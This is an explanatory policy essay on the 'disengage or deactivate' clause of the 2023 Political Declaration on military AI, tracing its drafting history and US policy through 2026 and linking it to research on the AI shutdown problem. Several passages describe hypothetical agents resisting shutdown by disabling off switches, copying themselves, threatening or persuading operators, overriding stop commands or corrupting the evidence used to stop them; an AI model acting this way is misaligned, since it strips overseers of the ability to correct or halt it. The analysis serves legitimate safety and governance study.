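# The "disengage or deactivate" commitment in the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, and the shutdown problem

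## What the commitment says and what the shutdown problem is

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) is a set of ten guidelines on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). It is not legally binding. The United States presented it in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised version that November, with the first endorsements. Under the last guideline, Paragraph J, states should have safeguards against failures, for example disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behavior.

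AI safety researchers study the shutdown problem, which the drafters of the Declaration did not take up. The problem is how to design an agent (a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal) that is useful, shuts down when told to, and does not try to influence whether anyone tells it to. A truck does not pose this problem, because nothing in it affects whether the driver turns the key, but an agent that can model its own off switch might.

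### A political promise

The Hague meeting was the first international summit entirely about military AI. According to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the United States used the meeting to present a text it had worked on with a few other countries. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the text. Later that month, the Pentagon's news service reported 47 endorsements (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

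Endorsement creates no legal duty. In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the Declaration neither alters existing obligations nor adds new ones. Their reading carries some weight because Shawn Steene advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy and took part in developing the text. All ten measures are things that states "should" do, but the first item in a closing list of what endorsing states "will" do is to implement those measures. Endorsing states therefore promise to implement a set of recommendations.

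The same year, in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the United States opposed firmer language. The chair's draft stated that those responsible for using such a weapon "must be in a position, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it. According to Boulanin, the American and British delegations objected that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains no such requirement, and that the draft set a higher standard than other weapons have to meet. The delegates settled on a more abstract sentence about the need for control. The United States was evidently willing to accept the ability to interrupt a system as good practice, but not as a legal requirement.

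### The wording of Paragraph J

The commitment in the November text begins "States should implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities". It gives two examples of safeguards. One is being able to detect consequences that nobody intended and to avoid them. The other is being able to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", and it applies "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior".

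The commitment has four elements, which an invented case can illustrate. An uncrewed patrol boat leaves the stretch of water its commander assigned to it. *Detecting* means that a person notices the departure or a monitoring program flags it. *Avoiding* means keeping the departure from causing harm, for instance with a lock that disables the boat's gun outside the assigned area. *Responding* means acting on the boat itself, such as by taking over the steering from shore or stopping the engine. The *trigger* for the response is the boat doing something nobody intended.

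The trigger is the loosest of the four. The Declaration explains what it means by artificial intelligence and autonomy but leaves "unintended behavior" undefined. The phrase could mean behavior that the designer, the commander, or the operator on shift did not intend, and these can differ. For example, a system may do exactly what its specification calls for and still surprise the officer who deployed it. Steene and Jenks point out that lawful conduct can have unintended consequences, so unintended behavior is not necessarily unlawful. The verb "demonstrate" ties the response to behavior that has already occurred.

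Paragraph J gives deactivation as an example of a response, which is itself an example of a safeguard, so a state could comply through other safeguards. One official American description, which Steene and Jenks quote, refers to high-consequence applications that "are capable of being deactivated", which is firmer than the November text. Vergun's official summary leaves deactivation out, although he prints the full measure further down.

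But the commitment's scope is very wide. The drafters use "military AI capabilities" to mean weapons and also software for payroll, recruitment, logistics and intelligence, and Steene and Jenks apply Paragraph J to all of it. They read "appropriate" to mean that the worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more stringent the safeguard must be. They also place safeguards in design and development as well as in operation. Their one concrete example is the AI-enabled equipment that monitors a space-launch vehicle and destroys it if something goes wrong, faster than a person could. No human triggers the destruction, and the rocket has no means of interfering with the explosive charge.

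### Disengaging and deactivating

Disengaging a system means stopping its current action or removing its control of some function, though the system may stay switched on. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and takes the controls has disengaged it, but the computer still runs and may still display a recommended course. Deactivating a system means switching it off, as when an operator cuts the motor of a small drone.

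Disengaging the autopilot works because a pilot is in the seat, but an uncrewed aircraft with a lost link (a broken communication channel to its operator) has nobody to hand over to. Deactivating can itself do damage, since a drone whose motor is shut off falls on whatever is underneath. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of stopping powers from escalators to AI, gives the chemical plant as the classic case. An abrupt halt there can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the process down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act accordingly requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Paragraph J has no such qualifier, although the word "appropriate" leaves room for one.

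### Agents, goals and the shutdown problem

The Declaration describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum that involves operating "without further human intervention after activation". Neither description involves a goal, so software that only sorts satellite photographs counts as AI. Agents are a narrower class. Perez describes an agentic AI system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, and says it differs from a chatbot because it has direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services. This access lets it delete a file itself rather than only recommend the deletion.

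A machine can be said to have a goal without having wishes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) suggests that readers who dislike talk of machines wanting things can instead think of the agent as acting *as if* it wanted something, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent. The paper's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero does not represent the fact that people could shut it down and has no way of stopping them, so its shutdown depends only on what people want, whatever goal is attributed to it.

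Thornley compares MuZero with an imaginary agent called Robot. Robot has a goal, information that humans could shut it down, and the power to interfere, perhaps by disabling its own off switch. Whether Robot shuts down depends on its goal as well as on what people want. The interference need not be physical. An agent could copy itself to other servers or make promises or threats, as well as block access to its power supply.

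*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a common worry that an AI would prevent people from turning it off because being turned off would get in the way of its goals. The AI would not need to fear death to have this reason. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same argument applies to many other tasks.

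Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues first formulated the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They observe that programmers can easily make a simple agent stop at the press of a button. This becomes difficult once the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building other agents that have no button. Thornley breaks the task into three conditions: the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

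The agent must not *cause* the button to be pressed because an agent that placed a high value on being switched off might do harm on purpose so that its programmers would press it. The agent must also be competent, since a machine that does nothing is easy to stop. Competence matters commercially too, because Thornley warns that if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't reliably shut down.

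Accepting shutdown is one part of a wider property called corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates correction in general, does not deceive its operators, and keeps the means of correcting it in working order. An agent could therefore stop promptly on command and still not be corrigible, for example if it had spent the previous week giving false reports about what it was doing.

Soares and colleagues use a shutdown button as a small formal model for studying correction, and nobody in this literature expects the solution to be a literal button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a shutdown *request* and limits the duty to obey to specified circumstances. That version is closer to military practice, where a stop command may travel by radio and the sender's identity matters, because a weapon that stopped for anybody who asked would also stop for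 the enemy. Perez cites a civilian case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Failure and resistance

Two uncrewed aircraft might both keep flying after their operators order them to stop. One never received the command because its radio was broken. The other received it, but its planning software, which has the goal of completing a survey, had earlier changed a setting so that stop commands have no effect. The two cases look the same from the ground, but the first is a failure and the second is resistance, because the system acted to keep going.

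Military policy on autonomous weapons is mostly about failure. One purpose of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of "failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the 2012 version listed causes of failure including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Cyber attack is an intermediate case between accidental failure and a machine that itself resists commands. Armed forces have long planned for someone deliberately working against their commands, but they have assumed that this would be a person outside the machine.

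Perez argues that the law has always assumed that machines, unlike people, won't try to evade a stop order. A train is hard to stop only because of its momentum. In Volkswagen's diesel scandal, managers and engineers rigged the cars to cheat on emissions tests. A sufficiently capable agent is different because it can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat that mechanism.

The difference affects how much a backup helps. Suppose a stop command has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each of two radio channels. If the faults are independent, both channels fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, which is why engineers like redundancy. One lightning strike can disable both radios, which makes joint failure more likely than that. But lightning does this only by accident, while an agent that acts to keep going might disable one radio and then look for the other.

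Perez separates the AI model, which only produces output, from the ordinary program that turns the output into actions. Output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until that program executes it, and people can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection. This is a reason to worry less about an agent in a data center. It applies less well to an aircraft that has lost its communications link, because the model and the program are both on board and out of reach.

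Researchers also use "shutdown resistance" more loosely, for any behavior by which a system keeps running or working despite a stop instruction, whatever the cause. The cause may be a goal that shutdown would frustrate, or just confusion about which of two instructions takes priority. Researchers disagree about how often capable agents would deliberately resist. Thorstad argues that the standard argument for expecting resistance needs substantial further assumptions, since an agent may have several goals, and respect for human preferences could be one that outweighs staying on. Perez takes the danger seriously but concedes that experiments so far show only that such behavior is possible, not that it is common.

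Paragraph J applies equally to the two aircraft, because its trigger is unintended behavior and both show it. But a state that relies on deactivation as its safeguard assumes that its operators will notice the problem in time to send the command, and that the system will stop once it receives it. A broken machine does nothing to hide its condition, whereas an agent, as Perez notes, can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. Does a promise to be able to switch a system off still hold when the system acts to stay on?

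## How the wording changed between 2019 and 2023

Paragraph J goes back to October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board recommended five principles for military AI and called the last one "Governable". The board is a panel of people from industry, universities and think tanks who advise the US Department of Defense. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, printed both the draft of this principle and the wording the board approved. The board's *AI Principles*, a supporting document, gives the approved wording with notes.

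The Pentagon issued a shorter version in February 2020, in the press release *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. NATO put a similar principle into its AI strategy in October 2021. The State Department issued its text in February 2023, and *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists the measures. The November 2023 text replaced it.

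| Version | The duty | Words on stopping | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, October 2019 | AI systems "should be designed and engineered" with the ability | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Board's approved text, 31 October 2019 | Same | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Same |
| Pentagon, February 2020 | The Department "will design and engineer" AI with the ability | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |
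| NATO, October 2021 | AI applications "will allow for" the ability | "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended behaviour" |
| February text, 2023 | States "should design and engineer" AI with the ability | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "unintended behavior" |
| November text, 2023 | States "should implement appropriate safeguards" | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" | "unintended behavior" |

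The Pentagon's principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. NATO's later principle is weaker, because it mentions disengaging and deactivating only as examples of how people might respond. The February text went back to calling for the ability itself, but the November text again gives the two actions only as examples. It also uses NATO's phrase "when such systems demonstrate", which appears in no other version.

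### The Board's amendment

The Board's work followed a protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's part in the project, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Board to recommend ethical principles. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the Board.

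Under the draft, AI systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" and to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. Read literally, this means that the AI system itself does the disengaging or deactivating. Breaking Defense took the sentence to mean that a military AI should diagnose its own faults and switch off whatever was causing them, and considered this beyond the AI of the time.

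Members of the Defense Innovation Board changed the sentence to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" during a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. They approved all five principles unanimously, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019).

Two members explained the amendment to reporters that day. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, said the draft had already allowed for a person to stop the system, but his colleague Danny Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin himself stressed automated ways of stopping a system, which he said need not be intelligent. Conventional software with if-then rules could monitor a cleverer but less predictable program, or a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Michael McQuade of Carnegie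 Mellon University said the wording was neutral on whether a person, a simple automatic device or another AI controlled the off switch, and that the principle was about having a way to detect that a system is doing something it isn't intended to do.

It matters which of these stops the machine. A machine that switches itself off must detect its own fault, and a person's order must reach the machine and take effect. A hardware cut-out depends on neither, but it blocks only the actions its designers thought of. The amended principle permits all of these. Although Hillis got his word into the text, the members wrote "or", so a system with an automatic cut-off and no way for a person to stop it would comply.

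The Board explained in a footnote why it did not ask for more. It asked whether the Pentagon should build AI systems that it can disable completely, but noted that the military may already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point. A higher bar for AI therefore "could constrain the Department". The members were presumably thinking of weapons such as ballistic missiles in flight. They added that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as a reason for keeping the principle as they had framed it.

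That footnote is close to the shutdown problem. The supporting document also recommends designing systems for "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, and warns that this is difficult for systems that keep learning, because interruptions can distort what they learn. It cites research that found that agents trained by trial and error to maximize a reward can learn to behave optimally even though operators interrupt them, so the Board knew some of the early technical work on interrupting agents. It also lists "the ability of the system to modify itself" among the causes of failure that engineers should catalogue. Neither the Pentagon's 2020 press release nor Steene and Jenks's 2023 commentary discusses the subject.

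Klare reports that the Arms Control Association, the nongovernmental group that published his article, also asked the Board for a stricter rule, under which autonomous systems would deactivate automatically if they lost contact with their operators. This would have settled in advance what every system does after a lost link, but some systems would have crashed. The Board did not adopt the proposal. Its document recommends a looser approach, in which a system that finds itself outside its intended uses might ask an operator for guidance in some cases and halt in others.

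The word "escalatory" reflects a worry that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other so fast that commanders have no time to find an "off-ramp", the Board's term for a political or diplomatic way out of a crisis. The document models its remedy on the stock exchange circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices hit a preset threshold. A military equivalent might limit the amount of force a system may use, or decouple AI cyber systems from one another. Klare considered "Governable" the principle of most concern to arms control groups because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, above all in a nuclear crisis.

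### The Pentagon's shorter principle

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the Board's five principles in February 2020, with changes to the wording. The Pentagon cut "human or automated" and "escalatory or other" from "Governable" and replaced "unintended harm or disruption" with "unintended consequences".

The only first-hand explanation is general. In the Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers, who had made sure the language suited the department. He said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's recommendations, and noted that the Pentagon had gone further than the Board in another principle by expecting all "relevant personnel", rather than only "technical experts", to understand the technology.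 His remarks don't explain why the lawyers would object to "human or automated".

The Pentagon's deletion did not remove a requirement of human control, because the "or" in the Board's wording meant there had never been one. It did make the principle less clear about who or what may stop a system. Shanahan's paraphrase, quoted by PBS, was "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate", which leaves that just as open. Air Force Times expected the deletion to be contentious because the Board had debated whether to require explicitly that humans be able to stop a system.

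Dropping "escalatory" did not narrow the principle either, because the Board's phrase also covered "other behavior" and escalation was only an example. Without that example, though, nothing in the sentence directs engineers to consider a system that works well but provokes an adversary.

The Pentagon's version is in one respect the firmest of the six. The department changed the "should" in the Board's recommendation to "will" for systems under its own control. It also made the ability to disengage or deactivate those systems part of their design, which an engineer could check. However, the principle has no test for "unintended behavior", and the later versions kept the phrase without defining it.

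Shanahan told reporters that the principles were intentionally broad, to avoid binding soldiers to specific restrictions that could become outdated. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and objected that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Her objection applies to the November 2023 text, which uses "appropriate" to describe the safeguards, but not to the 2020 "Governable" principle, which did not contain the word.

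### NATO's "such as"

NATO's principle of "Governability" is similar but looser. Under it, AI applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems". An ally could therefore take other steps, such as restricting a system to a smaller area or handing one of its functions to a person.

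The strategy does not explain the change. It describes the principles as a baseline and notes that some allies already had their own. NATO may have chosen a list of examples because it is easier to reconcile with several national texts than a single required ability, but this is only a guess. When NATO later revised the strategy, it again listed governability among the six principles that allies had endorsed.

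### From "design and engineer" to "appropriate safeguards"

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the February text as "internationalizing" the Pentagon's and NATO's principles. The drafters of the February text returned to the Pentagon's form for the stop clause. It said that states "should design and engineer" their military AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems. A second sentence said that states "should also implement other appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of serious failures". A third suggested borrowing these safeguards from other military systems and from civilian AI.

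The word "other" implies that the ability to disengage or deactivate was one safeguard every system should have, and that states would choose further ones to suit the case. The November text commits states to safeguards in general and mentions disengaging or deactivating only as an example.

Suppose a state buys a small attack drone that picks its own target within an area marked on a map, and that nobody can recall during its last ten seconds of flight. Under a plain reading of the February text, the drone does not meet the commitment during those ten seconds, because it lacks the required ability. Under the November text, the state could argue that the boundary of the area, the short flight time and a testing program are its safeguards, and the state itself would judge whether they are "appropriate".

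The change weakened the clause in some respects but broadened it in others. The February text's additional safeguards were for "serious failures", whereas the November text covers all "failures". A state can also implement a safeguard without engineering it into the machine, for example by running a separate monitoring program on the network or authorizing an officer to cut a system's access to data. If an agent might tamper with its own off switch, a safeguard outside the agent could be more useful than one inside it.

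Paragraph I, the neighboring measure on testing, was edited in a similar way. The February text called for a monitoring process for AI that keeps learning after deployment, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". In the endorsed version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should ensure this "through processes such as monitoring". Here too a required method became an example, but the drafters kept a definite result that states should achieve, whereas the result in Paragraph J is only lower risk. Paragraph I may do more than Paragraph J to address the shutdown problem, because if an off switch counts as a critical safety feature, states should check that a system's learning after deployment has not disabled it.

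The drafters also cut a reference to human judgment. The February text called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", and the November text kept only the reference to care. The drafters also removed a suggestion that states discuss how to apply the measures to their arms exports.

There appears to be no public first-hand explanation of the new safeguard clause. The fullest account of the revision, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), is second-hand and does not discuss the clause. Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, attributes most of the edits to "haggling over individual words" among the many countries whose agreement the United States wanted. He writes that the measure on human control over nuclear weapons was dropped because many signatories felt that agreeing to constrain such weapons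 would legitimize them. He also writes that the revision abandoned the commitment to continued discussions, which is not quite right, because the drafters moved it to the list of things that endorsing states "will" do.

Negotiation is still the most likely cause. More than half of the endorsing states are European, according to Depp, and those in NATO had already accepted the "such as" form in 2021. In Breaking Defense's *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whom the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* names as the Declaration's writer, called the norms "things that all countries should be able to get behind". Every endorsing state's existing weapons already satisfy the clause, which makes it easy to support, though Horowitz was describing the norms in general and not this edit.

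### The drafters' commentary

Steene and Jenks wrote their commentary within days of the November text. They explain some word choices elsewhere in the declaration. For instance, they say states should "minimize" unintended bias because nobody can eliminate it, and they trace that measure to the Pentagon's principles and compare it with NATO's. On Paragraph J, they discuss only the final wording and don't mention that the February text had made the ability to deactivate a design requirement.

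Their reading offers a reason for the looser wording, though they do not present it as one. They apply Paragraph J to every military AI capability, including payroll software, and a built-in means of deactivation is not the most useful safeguard for all of them. If a payroll program underpays a battalion, the remedy is a corrected payment, and switching the program off might mean that nobody gets paid. They think the safeguard should match the possible consequences of failure, so a state that gives a dangerous system only a trivial safeguard does not comply with the measure. This makes "appropriate" more specific, and a critic could use it to argue that a system able to kill people by mistake needs a reliable way of stopping it. But the standard comes from a blog post by two commentators, and the endorsing states did not sign it.

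Their model case, the automated self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, also answers the question that the Pentagon's lawyers reopened in 2020. It brought back, as an example, the "automated" half of the Board's amendment, whose wording had been dropped. But it is an easy case, because engineers can specify in advance what counts as off course, and destroying the rocket is acceptable because the range below is deliberately kept empty. Few of the systems that Paragraph J covers have either advantage. If an intelligence program gradually begins to give bad advice, for example, there is no clear threshold for a monitor to detect.

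Two summaries make the Declaration sound stricter than it is. The State Department's summary refers to high-consequence applications "capable of being deactivated". This matches neither 2023 version, because the February text asked for the ability in all military AI, while the November text does not insist on it in any. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, also overstates the Declaration's force by summarizing it as something that "requires" endorsing states to act.

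### Is the wording too weak?

Campaigners attacked the Declaration on the day it appeared. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023) ranked its commitments "among the weakest of proposals made by any State" in the United Nations talks. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes a campaign official who called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaign, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the text prohibits nothing and sets no limits on where, for how long or with how much force such weapons may operate. It also accused the United States of retreating from its own position, since it had joined five other governments in a written proposal recognizing that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited.

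The campaign is right about prohibitions and limits, since neither 2023 version contains any. The closest they come is the measure that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", which each state defines for itself. The campaign overstates its case in saying that the Declaration fails to express the need for reliability and traceability. The February text called for rigorous testing across a system's whole life and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which are the usual means to both. The campaign also did not discuss the stop clause, which was at its most demanding in the February text it was criticising. Its objection fits the November version better.

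The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder and more exact about enforcement. Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable, so a state could endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". Paragraph J has a more basic problem, since a state that cannot deactivate a weapon might not be violating the measure at all.

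The American case for a non-binding text is that it can allow for changes in military AI and could attract states that would never sign a treaty. Corder, reporting for the Associated Press from The Hague, quoted Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, who wanted strong norms that allow for change because military uses of AI "will undoubtedly change in the coming years". Shanahan had made the same argument about the Pentagon's principles. The U.S. government told the United Nations in 2024 that the Declaration was "complementary to but independent from" the talks on autonomous weapons. On this view, the Declaration does not need prohibitions because states can negotiate them elsewhere. That argument is less persuasive because the United States also opposes a binding agreement in those talks.

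The February text called for the ability to stop a system, without prescribing a device. The Pentagon had already applied that wording to its own systems for three years. Changing technology is a good reason not to prescribe a particular device, since a rule written around a radio-controlled cut-off would be useless for software running in a data center. But advances in technology do not make the ability to stop a machine obsolete.

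The better argument for the November wording is in the Board's footnote. Armed forces use some weapons that nobody can recall, and a measure that demanded deactivation for all military AI would either rule out such weapons or be ignored. But the drafters had already singled out "high-consequence applications" in Paragraph C for oversight by senior officials. They could have asked for the ability to deactivate those systems, with an explanation where that is impossible, and left the rest to each state's judgment. The State Department's summary shows how short such a rule could have been. It would have kept most of the flexibility that Jenkins and Shanahan wanted, though fewer states might have endorsed the declaration.

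Outsiders can judge what Paragraph J means for a given weapon only if the state discloses which safeguards it chose. In the November text, endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures", but each state decides what is appropriate.

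## What governments have done to carry it out

Fifty-four states had endorsed the Declaration by their first plenary meeting in March 2024, up from 47 the previous November. According to a notice by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 people from 60 countries attended, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed the Declaration. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

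More states may have endorsed the Declaration since then, but an endorsement shows little about what a state does in practice. No endorsing state appears to have publicly explained which safeguards it chose under Paragraph J for a particular system, or whether it can switch that system off.

The United States may also no longer promote the Declaration very actively. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China appeared "increasingly detached" from one of the major international dialogues on military AI, at least for the moment. Horowitz was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy in January 2023, a month before the February 2023 text appeared. He and Kahn were describing a summit in Spain, not the Declaration, so their remark is only indirect evidence. But the Pentagon's most prominent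 announcements on autonomy in 2026 were about building autonomous systems faster.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a working version of Paragraph J is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, three weeks before American diplomats presented the February text of the Declaration. The directive repeats the "Governable" principle and adds rules that engineers can test.

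The most important of these requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radar trucks in one valley for forty minutes. If the time runs out while the drone is following a truck, or the truck leaves the valley, the drone must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing.

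This is disengagement, since the drone keeps flying. The drone does it without an order, so it can disengage even if it loses its communications link. But it has to detect that it has crossed a limit. A clock and a satellite receiver make this easy for limits on time and location, but mistakes about the target are much harder to detect. If the drone classifies a school bus as a radar truck, its sensors will not show that it has crossed a limit.

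The weapon's interface must also show the system's status and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Because this refers to "functions", an operator might turn off automatic targeting while the navigation keeps running.

Clear procedures help only if the operator can reach the weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Only the subclass of "operator-supervised" weapons must let operators step in and terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. On this reading, the Pentagon could field a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, provided it ends the engagement by itself when it reaches its limits. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according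 to Breaking Defense.

The directive makes some supervised weapons easier to approve. Three senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must review them again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles don't need this review if they target only equipment, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. The design rules still apply after a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets them.

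The testing rules are more demanding than anything in the Declaration. Testers must put each weapon through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". When engineers later change the system, testers must make sure critical safety features have not degraded. Trials must also show, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

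The reprogramming test covers part of what researchers call corrigibility. It shows whether people can change the weapon's software after deployment, but not whether the software would resist the change. The directive's rules against tampering concern "unauthorized parties", such as enemy hackers. A tester could check for resistance by sending a stop command in the middle of a mission that the software is trained to complete. The phrase about emergent behavior is broad enough to include such a trial, but the directive does not specify one.

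The directive is also more specific than Paragraph J about what may go wrong. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Under the directive, minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". Thornley's condition that an agent be competent has the same purpose.

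The directive is more precise, but its scope is much narrower. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, AI systems that are not weapons, and autonomous cyber capabilities. The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters most for the shutdown problem. Software that breaks into enemy networks is more like the agents that researchers worry about than a drone is, because it may be able to copy itself to other machines. The "Governable" principle and Paragraph J still apply to such software, but the directive's rules on stopping and testing do not.

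### American policy in 2026

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, which is a slight exaggeration because Horowitz had attributed the 2023 reissue to a rule that the department revisit its directives every ten years. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

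Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reorganizing to buy more autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His memorandum of the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare the command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. The next day, the Army issued instructions to speed up several kinds of autonomous system, including combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the command by early December.

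The rules on stopping a system still apply when militaries field systems faster. But those rules depend on testers and reviewers, who would have more systems to examine in less time.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to turn many of the safeguards into law. Its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI. The systems would also need methods for intervention or termination and a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Read literally, the draft would close the gap the directive leaves for weapons that nobody supervises. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

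The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be as useful as the rule on termination, because an armed force without such a record cannot know how often its operators tried to stop a system or how often they succeeded. However, the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

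A committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. In October, the National Law Review noted that only the Senate's version of the bill would create a robotics command. It is also uncertain whether the provisions on stopping will become law.

### The A Coruña summit and the Geneva talks

The summit that Horowitz and Kahn had in mind took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It was the third in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which began in The Hague. Of the 85 participating countries, 35 endorsed the summit's 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had supported the results of the earlier summits.

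UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, relaying a Reuters report, gives several reasons for the drop. Delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defense minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments see the need for restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries press ahead. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised the summit, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. Other countries joined later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still without the United States or China.

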